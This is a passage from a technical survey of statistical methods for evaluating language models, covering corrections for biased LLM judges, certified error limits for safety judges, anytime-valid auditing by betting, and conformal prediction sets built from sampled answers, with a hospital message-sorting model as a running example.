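An older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, uses two properties of the judge. Its sensitivity q₁ is the probability that it accepts a correct output, and its specificity q₀ is the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. If a share θ of outputs is correct, the judge will accept a share

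p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

because it accepts most of the correct outputs and some of the incorrect ones. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this to language models. They describe a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. It overrates systems whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above 75%. A system that is right 50% of the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, so a true gap of 40 points is measured as 24.

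In the hospital's sample, the judge accepts 144 of the 160 decisions that clinicians accept and rejects 36 of the 40 that they reject, so both rates are 90%. It accepts 74% overall, and the formula gives an accuracy of (0.74 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80 = 80%. That matches the other estimates, but the margin is different:

| Method | Estimated failure rate | 95% margin (normal approximation) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 26% | ±0.9 points, around a biased estimate |
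| 200 human labels alone | 20% | ±5.5 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 20% | ±5.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 20% | ±4.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight | 20% | ±3.8 points |

Lee and colleagues accept that their estimator can vary more than the alternatives, but they prefer it because it can remain accurate when the failure rate differs between the labelled data and the new data. Suppose the failure rate rises from 20% to 40%, but the judge still recognises 90% of good decisions and 90% of bad ones. The judge rejects 42% of the new decisions. On the labelled data it overstated the failure rate by 6 points, so prediction-powered inference subtracts 6 and gives 36%. The correction based on sensitivity and specificity gives the correct 40%.

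That advantage depends on an assumption statisticians call label shift, which is that the mix of correct and incorrect outputs may change, but the outputs within each class must look the same as before. This often fails when the evaluated model changes. Suppose a new sorting model has the same true accuracy of 80% but gives more persuasive explanations. The judge still accepts 90% of its correct decisions but now catches only 70% of its mistakes, so it accepts 78% of its decisions overall. Correcting with the old 90% rates gives an accuracy of 85%, so the new model appears 5 points better only because the judge misses more of its mistakes.

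The correction also becomes unreliable when the judge is close to guessing. The denominator q₀ + q₁ − 1 is 0 for a judge that accepts correct and incorrect outputs equally often, and dividing by a number near 0 magnifies sampling error. If both of the judge's rates were 60%, the hospital's 200 labels would give a margin of 34 points, compared with 5.5 points without the judge.

Lee and colleagues reduce the margin by choosing how many correct and incorrect examples to include in the labelled set. They use a small pilot, for instance ten of each, to find which of the judge's two error rates contributes more uncertainty, then assign most of the remaining labels to the corresponding class. Their interval accounts for uncertainty in both error rates and in the judged sample, but it still relies on a normal approximation.

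### Reporting a judged evaluation

A judge's score alone omits most of what a reader needs to assess it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that evaluators state whether and how they corrected the score, how many labelled examples they used, and whether those examples came from the model under evaluation. They should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and explain which sources of randomness the final score's interval covers. For example, running a judge five times on the same outputs measures its consistency but not its agreement with people.

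Comparisons between models need the most care. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* argues that evaluators must justify using one labelled set for several models, and that a clear difference in the judge's quality between two models is a strong warning against sharing the set. When the models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead. The safest design draws a separate random sample of human labels for each model, although this multiplies the cost.

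All of these corrections treat the human verdict as the truth. Two clinicians may disagree about a message, so before it draws the sample, the hospital needs a rule for settling disagreements. Its guarantee then applies to the verdicts that rule produces.

### Buying expert labels only where the model is unsure

A corrected average does not reveal which outputs are failures. Sometimes a team needs a label on every item, for example to build a searchable archive or to train another system. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, mix model labels with expert labels so that, with probability at least 1 − α, at most a share ε of the finished dataset is wrong. The procedure has four steps:

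1. A model labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score.
2. Experts label a random sample of the items.
3. For each score *u*, the team uses the sample to compute an upper bound on L(u), the share of the whole dataset that the model mislabels with an uncertainty of *u* or less.
4. The team finds the lowest score at which this bound exceeds ε. It keeps the model's labels below that score and buys expert labels for everything at or above it.

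The team doesn't have to correct for the number of bounds it computes, because L(u) can only grow as *u* increases. Let u\* be the lowest score at which the true L(u) exceeds ε. Keeping model labels is safe as long as the threshold is no higher than u\*. The threshold can end up higher only if the bound at u\* is below ε although the true share is above it, and the probability that this one bound is wrong is at most α.

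The theorem treats the dataset as fixed, and the only randomness comes from choosing which items to send to experts, so the items don't need to be independent or come from one source. The guarantee is exact if the team uses a finite-sample bound in step 3 and approximate if it uses one based on the central limit theorem. Either way, it covers only this dataset's labels, so next month's messages need a new sample.

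Candès reports results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on three collections of news text, with a target of at most 5% wrong labels at 95% confidence:

| Task | Error of GPT-4o alone | Error of the mixed labels | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation in headlines | 18.6% | 3.8% | 18% |
| Stance on global warming | 24.8% | 4.6% | 28% |
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 4.1% | 14% |

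The average error met the target on all three tasks, but experts still had to supply most of the labels, probably because the uncertainty scores did not separate correct labels from wrong ones well. GPT-4o labelled 81% of the headlines correctly, so a score that ranked every correct label ahead of every wrong one would have saved about 86% of the expert labels. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, an image classifier with a slightly higher error rate of 21.7% saved 60% of the expert labels, which suggests that its scores separated correct labels from wrong ones much better.

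The 5% limit applies to the finished dataset as a whole, not to the model's labels alone. If experts supplied the other 82% of the headline labels, all the errors are in the 18% from GPT-4o, and about one in five of those labels is wrong. That error rate is no better than GPT-4o's average on the whole collection. Anyone who later uses only the machine-labelled part can't rely on the 5% figure.

Candès and colleagues suggest two ways to save more labels. A team can adjust the scores for groups of items on which the model is consistently overconfident or underconfident, or it can send each item to whichever of several models is most reliable for it.

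### Certifying the judge itself

The methods so far leave the judge unchanged and use human labels to correct the average of its judgements. An organisation that trains its own judge may instead want an upper limit on how often the judge is wrong. The certificates of Lamb and colleagues, introduced in the first section, provide this limit using the same labelled examples that trained the judge. The limit applies to requests and responses from one frozen system and holds with 95% confidence over the draw of those examples.

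Lamb and colleagues start from existing safety judges with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. They leave those weights alone and train an adaptor, a small set of additional numbers that adjusts the judge's behaviour. They then round the numbers, compress them into a file and count its bits. The method divides the permitted chance of error δ among all the adaptors that training could have produced, and an adaptor with a file of *b* bits gets a share of roughly 2^(−b). Shorter files get larger shares, and the design of the code ensures that the shares add up to at most 1. In the simple formula from the first section, this puts *b* ln 2 in the place of ln|H|:

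p ≤ k/m + √( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

This is why file length matters so much. Common LoRA adaptors take between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. Even at the lower end, the formula gives a margin of 96 points with 300,000 examples, and every LoRA certificate in the study was 100%, which guarantees nothing. The smallest adaptor for a judge with 32 layers stores one two-bit number per layer. Earlier versions also stored a 16-bit scaling factor for each layer, for a total of 576 bits. Sharing one factor across all the layers cuts the total to 80 bits.

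With the shared factor and a tighter bound than the formula above, the results across five judges were:

| Benchmark | Labelled examples | Error on separate test data | Certified upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14% to 20% | 36% to 40% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13% to 20% | 26% to 31% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 14% to 28% | 18% to 32% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16% to 21% | 17% to 23% |

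The limits are close to the measured error on the large benchmarks and loose on the small ones. The study also certifies limits on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the judge's stated probability and the outcome. On Egida those limits are 0.31 to 0.34, worse than the 0.25 a judge would score by always answering "50%". Compressing the adaptors so heavily also raised the error rate on BeaverTails by 2 to 7 points compared with ordinary LoRA adaptors.

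Holding some labels back for an ordinary test is a strong alternative to the certificates. Lamb and colleagues find that their certificates are tighter when the held-out share is very small, but a held-out test does better on the two smallest benchmarks once about 10% of the examples are set aside. For Egida, that is only about 80 examples. The certificates are most useful to a team that can't hold out even that many.

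A certificate no longer holds if any part of the frozen system or the distribution of requests changes. It still holds for hostile requests if the certification sample came from the same mix of requests. If the adaptor is unchanged, renewing the certificate takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution. The underlying judge must also be independent of the certification sample, which is hard to confirm for public benchmarks. Lamb and colleagues say only that they are not aware of their benchmarks having been in the judges' training data.

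Someone who can only query a judge through an interface can't train an adaptor, but they can still choose among prompts for the judge if they apply the earlier correction for the number of candidate prompts.

A limit on a judge's error rate also limits the failure rate of the system it grades, because the judge's rejection rate can differ from the true failure rate by at most the judge's error rate. If a judge with a certified limit of 17% rejected 26% of a very large sample from the certified distribution, the true failure rate would lie between 9% and 43%. This method needs no further human labels, but the range is much wider than the one from the hospital's 200 labels. The certificate is better suited to a judge that blocks or allows individual responses, because its own error rate matters most there. Later sections use judges to label the separate claims in a long answer.

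## Searching for failures and stopping at any time

The methods so far need a random sample whose size the team fixes before seeing any results. People searching for a model's weaknesses usually work differently. A hospital auditor might check a few messages, notice that the model misjudged one about a drug dose, look for more about doses, and stop once the problem seems clear. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that practitioners often assemble only 10 to 50 test cases this way, and shows what such an audit can prove.

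### How searching and stopping break ordinary tests

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate assumes that the auditor looks at the data once. Each time the auditor repeats the test as results arrive, there is another chance of a false alarm. With roughly normal data and ten evenly spaced looks, the chance of at least one is about 19%. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) explains that an auditor who keeps testing until a false alarm occurs will get one with probability 100%, although the wait may be extremely long. The practice is common, and *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

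One remedy is to fix the number of looks at the data in advance and make the test stricter at each one. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) borrows this method from clinical trials. On a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, it cut the evaluation needed by 80% for users who accept a margin of 2.5 points. The method relies on independent observations and a normal approximation. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) instead stops testing once a Bayesian interval is narrow enough. This saved 57% to 97% of the planned trials in nine settings, but in one simulation, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch also warns that choosing items based on earlier results may invalidate the decision to stop.

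Choosing items this way also makes it impossible to estimate an average. If 12 of the auditor's 40 messages are failures, the 30% failure rate applies only to those 40. The rate for the whole inbox could be 1% or 25%, because nobody knows how much more likely the auditor was to pick a troublesome message than an ordinary one.

An evaluator can recover the average if a computer picks the cases with known, non-zero probabilities, as with the earlier correction for judges. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses these probabilities to build a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average with probability at least 1 − α. This lets the evaluator stop at any point. The method uses earlier models' results to predict which questions will be most informative, and the intervals remain valid even if the predictions are poor.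 However, picking questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than the paper's adaptive rules. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) also lets the sampling policy change during an audit, provided it assigns probabilities. An auditor who picks cases on hunches has no such probabilities, so they need to test a different kind of claim.

### Betting against a claim

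Suppose the hospital claims that its model sorts at least 90% of messages correctly in every sizeable subgroup. An auditor who doubts this starts with 1 unit of play money. Before each draw, the auditor names a subgroup and bets that the success rate there is only 70%. The result multiplies the money by the probability it would have at a 70% success rate, divided by its probability at 90%:

- A failure multiplies it by 0.30/0.10 = 3.
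- A success multiplies it by 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78.

If the true success rate in the chosen subgroup is *v*, the expected multiplier is

3(1 − v) + (7/9)v = 3 − (20/9)v.

This is 1 when *v* is 90% and less than 1 when *v* is higher. If the hospital's claim is true, the auditor can't expect to make money on any subgroup, no matter how they use earlier results to choose it. Making a lot of money is therefore evidence against the claim.

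The auditor's running total is an e-process, a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis (the claim being tested). This bound holds whenever the auditor stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the results so far.

The threshold for rejecting the claim follows from this definition. Let E_t be the evidence after *t* draws. Suppose the auditor stops as soon as the evidence reaches 1/α, or after *N* draws if it never does, and let E_τ be the evidence at that moment. If the claim is true, E_τ has an expected value of at most 1. It therefore can't reach 1/α with probability greater than α, because those cases alone would push its expected value above 1. So

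P(E_t ≥ 1/α for some t ≤ N) = P(E_τ ≥ 1/α) ≤ α.

The limit is the same for every *N*, so it also holds for an audit with no planned end. This result is Ville's inequality, which *Betting on Bets* (2026) describes as an extension of Markov's inequality to all times at once. With α = 5%, the auditor rejects the claim when the evidence reaches 20, so three failures and one success are enough (3 × 3 × 3 × 0.78 ≈ 21).

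### Choosing the bet and paying for flexibility

The 70% in the bet affects how fast the evidence grows, but not whether the test is valid. If the auditor keeps drawing from a subgroup with a true success rate of 70%, the evidence takes between 20 and 27 draws on average to reach the threshold. At 80%, the average is at least 160 draws. Above about 81%, the evidence tends to shrink, even if the subgroup is still below the 90% target. Ramdas and colleagues explain that the evidence grows fastest when the bet matches the true rate. The auditor doesn't know that rate, but can revise the bet before each draw using earlier results.

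Allowing an audit to stop at any time reduces its statistical power. A conventional test on 25 messages from one subgroup chosen in advance would detect a success rate of 70% about 81% of the time. The bet on 70% would do so within 25 draws only 71% of the time. The bet is also more cautious than a 25-draw audit requires. When the true success rate is 90%, it raises a false alarm within those draws 2.4% of the time, because the 5% allowance has to cover an audit of any length. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) criticises e-processes for often losing substantial power when the maximum sample size is fixed. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how an auditor who commits to a maximum number of draws can use a threshold below 1/α. Monitoring beyond that maximum may then break the guarantee.

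The e-process also allows someone else to continue an unfinished audit. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the example of a scientist who plans to toss a coin 280 times and call it biased if at least 154 tosses are heads. If the result falls short, the scientist has used up the permitted chance of error and can't simply add tosses. If each batch of data is instead summarized by an e-value, which measures the evidence in that batch, a second scientist can toss the coin another 50 times and multiply the new e-value by the old one.

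However, auditors may not leave out a disappointing batch. If 20 teams audit the model separately and publish only the strongest result, the chance of a false alarm could be as high as 64%. The teams can avoid this by averaging their e-values, since the average is also an e-value.

### The model's null and the auditor's null

Zhou and colleagues define a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least a share ε of requests and has an average score below a target *q*. They test two hypotheses side by side:

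- The model's null is that no failure mode exists, so every subgroup of at least the minimum size scores *q* or higher.
- The auditor's null is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode. At some point within the first *m* draws, the strategy begins choosing only subgroups that score below *q*, and it continues to do so from then on.

The bet on 70% tests the null hypothesis about the model. Rejecting that hypothesis shows that a failure mode exists, but doesn't identify the worst subgroup or measure its failure rate.

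To test the auditor's null, the procedure bets in the opposite direction. Suppose *q* is 90% and the bet is that the success rate in the chosen subgroups is 97%. Each success multiplies the evidence by 0.97/0.90, or about 1.08, and each failure multiplies it by 0.03/0.10, or 0.3. The evidence reaches 20 after 40 successes in a row. Before draw *m*, an auditor who is about to find a failure mode can look exactly like one who never will, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance. The bet therefore starts only at draw *m*.

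The model passes the audit if the evidence against the auditor's null reaches 20. Strictly, this shows only that at least one of the subgroups chosen from draw *m* onwards met the target. A model with a failure mode could therefore pass if the search strategy kept switching between good and bad subgroups, or if it never tested the subgroups where the model fails. A pass applies only to the model and search strategy used, and a weak strategy makes passing easier.

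The auditor can allow each of the two tests a 5% chance of error, rather than splitting the 5% between them. If the auditor's strategy settles on a failure mode, then a failure mode exists, so the two nulls can't both be true and at most one can be wrongly rejected.

A pass is informative about the model itself only if the auditor is good enough. Zhou and colleagues require asymptotic consistency, which means that whenever a failure mode exists, the scores of the subgroups that the strategy selects must eventually settle below *q*. Under this condition, as *m* grows without limit, the auditor's null is true exactly when the model's null is false, so a pass certifies that no failure mode exists. For example, a strategy can meet the condition by sampling at random and training a second model on the results to predict where the first one fails.

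### How strict the model's null is

Testing only a list of subgroups chosen in advance can miss unfair treatment of other subgroups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that approves only black men and white women, in a population split evenly by race and gender. It approves half of each race and half of each gender, so it looks fair on either attribute alone, but it rejects every black woman and every white man.

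Covering every possible subgroup is too strict. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier could then be accused of unfairness to the group of people it misclassifies. Setting a minimum subgroup size only partly solves this. Suppose the hospital's model always gives the same answer to the same message, ε is 5% and *q* is 90%. If the model fails on 1% of all messages, those failures plus four times as many correctly sorted messages form a subgroup making up 5% of the inbox, with a success rate of 80%, which is below *q*. For such a model, the model's null amounts to a claim that the overall failure rate is at most 0.5%.

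Rejecting that claim may reveal little about which patients the model serves badly. Kearns and colleagues consider only simple subgroups, such as those defined by combinations of a person's attributes. The hospital could similarly limit its claim to subgroups defined by combinations of age, language and topic. The bets remain valid if the auditor chooses only among those subgroups.

### Experiments on science questions and clinical notes

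Zhou and colleagues tried the procedure on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions. They simulated whether a model answered each question correctly, which let them control where it failed. The target was 85%, the minimum subgroup size was 5%, and α was 5%. In three settings, the model was weak at chemistry. Its chemistry accuracy varied with the level of the question, from 25% to 40% in the first setting, 50% to 75% in the second and 60% to 77% in the third. In a fourth setting, the model had no failure mode. They ran each setting 100 times, with up to 250 labels per run and *m* set to 40.

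The adaptive auditor used small neural networks to predict the model's accuracy from the text of a question, and retrained them after every label. The most powerful betting method revised the predicted success rate as results arrived and spread the initial stake over many possible starting points. Spreading the stake helps because the auditor needs time to find a failure mode, and a bet that starts late isn't hurt by the model's earlier successes.

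The adaptive auditor detected failure modes far more often than auditors that fixed their sampling plan in advance. The fixed-plan auditors also often passed models that had a failure mode, which is how a weak auditor can produce a misleading certificate. An auditor that knew from the start which questions were hard for the model could reject the null hypothesis for that model after 15 to 25 labels. In the setting with no failure mode, no method raised a false alarm in 100 runs, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3% on each method's false-alarm rate in that setting.

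A second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Experts had already labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, for a total of 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts in 88% of these comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories and was below the target of 83% in 11 of them.

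In 40 runs of up to 400 labels each, the same way of betting again had the most power. It also needed the fewest labels, except when the auditor knew beforehand which categories were weak. The adaptive auditor had no access to the categories' accuracy, but it still sampled the weak ones more often (the rank correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84). The system did have failure modes, so this experiment measures how well the method detects them, not how often it raises false alarms.

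### Random draws within each subgroup

The expected multiplier is at most 1 only if the auditor draws at random from the chosen subgroup. Suppose the hospital's model fails on 40 of 10,000 archived messages. Even a subgroup of 500 that contains all 40 failures has a success rate of 92%, so the hospital's claim of 90% is true. An auditor who reads through the subgroup and picks the most suspicious messages might find three failures in a row, which would raise the evidence to 27 and lead the auditor to reject a true claim. With random draws, each message would have only an 8% chance of being a failure.

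The GPQA experiment doesn't test this condition. In the version that used the existing questions, the auditor usually labelled the question with the lowest predicted accuracy and removed it from the pool, so the questions were not drawn at random from a subgroup. This could not inflate the false-alarm rate in the setting with no failure mode, because every question there had at least an 85% chance of a correct answer. But a real subgroup can meet a target on average and still contain questions that the model always gets wrong. Removing messages after labelling them is also risky in a small subgroup, since each success removed raises the failure rate among those that remain. The auditor can avoid this by returning each message to the pool.

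Auditors who write their own test cases, as red teams do to provoke bad behaviour, face a similar difficulty. Zhou and colleagues advise them to describe their results in terms of the process that generated the cases. A failing subgroup may make up a smaller share of real requests than the minimum size, and a pass covers only the kinds of request the process tends to produce.

If an automated judge grades the answers, an auditor searching for low scores may find a subgroup where the judge marks correct answers as wrong. The low scores then reflect the judge's errors, so a team should have people check the apparent failures before attributing them to the model.

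### Whether the auditor is good enough

Asymptotic consistency describes what happens as the number of draws grows without limit, so no short audit can confirm it. If a failure mode makes up 5% of messages, 40 random draws have a 13% chance of missing it entirely and contain two of its messages on average. An auditor using a strategy that would eventually find the failure mode may still know almost nothing about it after 40 draws. Zhou and colleagues found similar results with *m* set to 10, 40 and 70, but those runs compare methods on a few simulated failure modes, so they can't show that an auditor would find others.

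Searching for failures can also be computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that checking a classifier for unfairness across a rich class of subgroups is as hard as a learning problem with no known efficient solution in the worst case, even for simple classes. Searching is still worthwhile because practical learning methods often do well anyway, but an auditor can't assume that a reasonable search would have found every failure mode.

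A team can test its auditor by planting failures of known size in a copy of the system and counting how often the auditor finds them. This measures the auditor's power only against failures the team thought to plant. The claim does not cover failures that affect less than the minimum share of requests, however good the auditor is.

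## Prediction sets from a model that can only be sampled

An audit can show that a model is weak on some kind of request, but a clinician reading a single answer needs to know which other answers might be correct. Split conformal prediction, mentioned in the first section, returns a set of answers and guarantees how often such sets contain a correct one. It works with any model, including one the hospital can only query. The guarantee is harder to achieve for free text, because the hospital can list every diagnosis it uses but not every sentence that would correctly answer a question.

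### From a rank to a prediction set

Suppose the hospital asks a model to choose each patient's diagnosis from a list of 20. It has 99 past cases in which clinicians established the right diagnosis, and nobody used those cases to build the system. The hospital can construct prediction sets as follows:

1. Choose a score that measures how doubtful a diagnosis looks for a given case. For example, ask the model 20 times and use the share of replies that name a different diagnosis.
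2. Compute the score of the right diagnosis in each of the 99 cases.
3. Sort these 99 scores and use the 90th smallest as the threshold, *q*.
4. For a new patient, return every diagnosis with a score of at most *q*.

The set contains the right diagnosis exactly when that diagnosis has a score of at most *q*. If no scores tie, this happens when at most 89 of the 99 calibration scores are smaller, so that the new score is among the 90 smallest of all 100. The cases are exchangeable and the hospital scores them all in the same way, so every rank is equally likely and the probability of coverage is 90/100.

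With *n* calibration examples and error level α, the threshold is the *k*th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Coverage is then k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). The extra 1 accounts for the new case. With 100 examples, for instance, the 90th smallest score would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the hospital must use the 91st. With fewer than nine examples, *k* is larger than *n*, and only the whole list guarantees 90%. Ties can only raise coverage.

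As the first section explained, the 90% is an average over calibration sets. With 99 independent cases and no ties, the coverage from one calibration set follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, the same as the 90th smallest of 99 uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. Coverage has a 46% chance of being below 90% and a 6% chance of being below 85%. To be at least 95% confident of 90% coverage, the hospital can use the 95th smallest score instead, which raises average coverage to 95% and makes the prediction sets larger.

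### Scores that need only text

The proof doesn't require the score to be accurate. If the hospital replaced it with a random number, each of the 20 diagnoses would have a 90% chance of entering the set. The sets would still contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, but would hold 18 diagnoses on average. A better score makes the sets smaller without changing the guarantee.

When an interface returns token probabilities, a common score is one minus the model's probability for the answer. Two methods from 2024, LofreeCP by Su and colleagues and ConU, work without those probabilities. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) describes both as black-box methods that score an answer by signals such as how often it recurs when the model answers the same question repeatedly. With ten draws, an answer's frequency can take only eleven values, so many answers tie. Su and colleagues therefore also use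 similarity in meaning.

Similarity matters even more in free text, where "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" should count as the same answer. Another model can group the replies by meaning, and the size of each group replaces the number of identically worded replies. If the replies are spread over many groups, this suggests that the sampled model is uncertain about the question as a whole.

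Asking the model how confident it is takes less compute. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) notes that these stated confidences tend to be too high. Split conformal prediction depends only on the order of the scores, so overconfidence alone doesn't enlarge the sets. The sets grow if the model gives 95% confidence for nearly every answer, because the score then hardly separates right answers from wrong ones.

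LofreeCP and ConU use only the model's replies to the current question, while Mbacke and colleagues also use its accuracy on similar questions. They find the closest matches in a labelled reference set, check how often the model answered those correctly, and train a small classifier on that record and existing scores to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. The classifier consistently outperformed the existing scores, although the best type of classifier varied by task. The estimate has no finite-sample guarantee of its own. A team can use it as the score for a prediction set, but then needs a third labelled set for calibration, in addition to the training and reference sets.

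### Reworded questions and image classifiers

Rewording a question can change a score even when the meaning stays the same. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this effect by averaging a score over several paraphrases of each question. The tests used multiple-choice questions with six options and a coverage target of 90%. On general-knowledge questions, a score computed from the model's option probabilities gave sets of 2.2 options on average with the original wording, and 2.6 after a language model reworded both the calibration and the test questions. With the paraphrase-aware score, the average grew only from 2.1 to 2.2.

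Another baseline in the same experiment looks much worse, with sets of 5.6 options after rewording. It scores an option with probability *p* as 1 − *p*, while the score behind the 2.6 figure is essentially −log *p*. Both scores rank the options in the same order, so they should give the same sets. The difference probably comes from rounding, which can make many values of 1 − *p* tie at 1.

Rewording only the test questions is riskier, because the calibration questions no longer represent them. Across five benchmarks, averaging the model's raw probabilities over six versions of each question gave 86% coverage in this setting, compared with 90% for the paraphrase-aware score. Most of the reduction in set size came from a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, so someone who can only query the model can't expect paraphrasing alone to shrink the sets as much.

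The guarantee still holds if the calibration questions are reworded in the same way as the test questions. If a chatbot rewrites patients' questions before passing them to the model, the hospital should calibrate on the rewritten versions. Xin and colleagues prove that calibrating on the original wording can also work, but only if rewording an already reworded question produces the same distribution of versions as rewording the original. Real users' rewordings are unlikely to meet that condition exactly.

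Image classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels, so split conformal prediction applies to them directly. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) find in *Are Foundation Models for Computer Vision Good Conformal Predictors?* that large pretrained vision models suit the method well, especially those built on Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They also got better results from models that link images and text after adapting them to a task with a few labelled examples.

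Fillioux and colleagues also found that correcting a model's probabilities made the sets larger when the conformal method adapts set size to each image. They favour a score called APS, which adds up the probabilities of all labels from the most likely down to the candidate, because it kept its coverage in several difficult scenarios. But a score can keep its coverage by producing large sets. When Xin and colleagues tested APS with split conformal prediction on one language model, Qwen3-8B, it covered at least 98.5% of the answers on every benchmark by returning nearly all six options.

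### When no draw contains the right answer

With free text, the only candidates for the prediction set are answers the model has produced. Suppose ten draws contain a correct answer for 85% of prompts. Returning all ten gives 85% coverage, and dropping some of them cannot raise it, so no score or threshold can reach 90% with those draws.

More draws help only if the model sometimes gets the question right. If each draw has a 20% chance of being correct, ten independent draws miss the right answer 11% of the time and thirty miss it 0.1% of the time. If the chance is 1%, thirty draws still miss it 74% of the time.

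Quach and colleagues (2023) developed conformal language modeling, an early method for free text that draws answers one at a time, filters them, and stops according to a calibrated rule. To calibrate the rule, they test various settings on labelled examples, correct for the number of tests, and keep a setting for which, with high probability, enough of the sets contain a correct answer. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, point out that the method gives valid sets only for coverage levels that the model can reach in a few attempts. ConU avoided this problem by assuming that the draws always contain a correct answer.

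Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, first estimate the lowest error level that the draws allow. They draw a fixed number of answers to each of n calibration questions, count the questions with no correct answer among the draws, and divide by n + 1. If 75 of 499 questions have no correct answer, the estimate is 75/500, or 15%. Their calibration rule also allows for a failure on the new question, so it needs an error level of at least 76/500, or 15.2%. The 15% limit in their theorem is therefore slightly too low by their own formula.

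The tests covered five models and six datasets, with 20 draws per question. Coverage typically fell short of targets that required an error level below the floor, and met or stayed close to the others. Extra draws lowered the floor by diminishing amounts. The score in this study uses token probabilities, and changing it altered the size of the sets but had little effect on coverage. By default, an answer counted as correct if its automatically measured similarity to a reference answer was at least 0.7, and stricter thresholds raised the floor. The hospital would need to check that this measure matches its clinicians' judgments.

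Wang and colleagues calibrate the number of draws instead. For each number up to a maximum, they count the calibration questions for which none of the draws is correct and compute the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the failure rate. They then choose the smallest number whose bound is within the target. Trying several numbers requires no correction, because extra draws can only add correct answers. The same argument applies to the thresholds in probably approximately correct labelling. If the maximum number of draws doesn't meet the target, the system abstains.

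A second step removes doubtful answers and is allowed to lose the correct ones for a share β of the questions that had any. If the sampling step fails on at most a share α, the combined limit is

α + β − αβ.

With the error levels for sampling and filtering both set to 5% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the limit on the overall miss rate is 9.75%, and five models had average miss rates between 7.7% and 8.9%. The high-confidence guarantee strictly covers only the sampling step, because the filter controls its error on average over calibration sets. The filter also uses token probabilities, but a team without them could substitute a score based on how often each answer recurs.

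### Estimating what the draws have missed

Noorani and colleagues keep the original coverage target by adding an entry to the set, "everything else", which stands for every answer the model has not produced. A set with this entry always contains the right answer, but the clinician can't use it to rule out any answer. Their method, CPQ, is designed to use the entry as rarely as possible while keeping the average number of draws within a budget.

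CPQ relies on an estimate of the missing mass, the probability that another draw would give an answer not seen so far. Suppose ten draws produce one answer five times, another twice, and three others once each. Many answers that appear only once suggest that more are still unseen. If N₁ answers appeared once and N₂ appeared twice in *t* draws, then

missing mass ≈ N₁/t

reduction from one more draw ≈ 2N₂/t².

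Here the estimated missing mass is 3/10, or 30%, and another draw should reduce it by about 2 × 1/100, or 2 percentage points. CPQ stops drawing when the estimated reduction falls below a threshold, so easy prompts use few draws and leave more of the budget for others. Noorani and colleagues tune this threshold on part of the labelled data.

The sets are calibrated on the rest of the labelled data. An answer the model has produced gets a score between 0 and 1, equal to 1 minus its estimated probability. "Everything else" gets a score between 1 and 2, equal to 2 minus the missing mass. It therefore enters a set only if the calibrated threshold is above 1. As the threshold rises, it enters first for the prompts with the largest missing mass.

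For the model that produces a correct answer for 85% of prompts, the entry has to raise coverage by 5 points to reach 90%. An ideal score would add the entry to only 5% of sets, all missing the right answer. If the missing mass were unrelated to whether a set lacked the right answer, a third of all sets would need the entry.

Missing mass measures how varied the model's answers are, so it can be low even when the model is consistently wrong. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the estimated missing mass is zero. The coverage guarantee still holds because CPQ calibrates on correct answers, but more of the other sets will need to include "everything else" to make up for such prompts.

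Noorani and colleagues compared CPQ with conformal language modeling and a later variant, SCOPE-Gen. They added "everything else" to both of the older methods and gave CPQ the same average number of draws. The table shows how often each method needed the extra entry:

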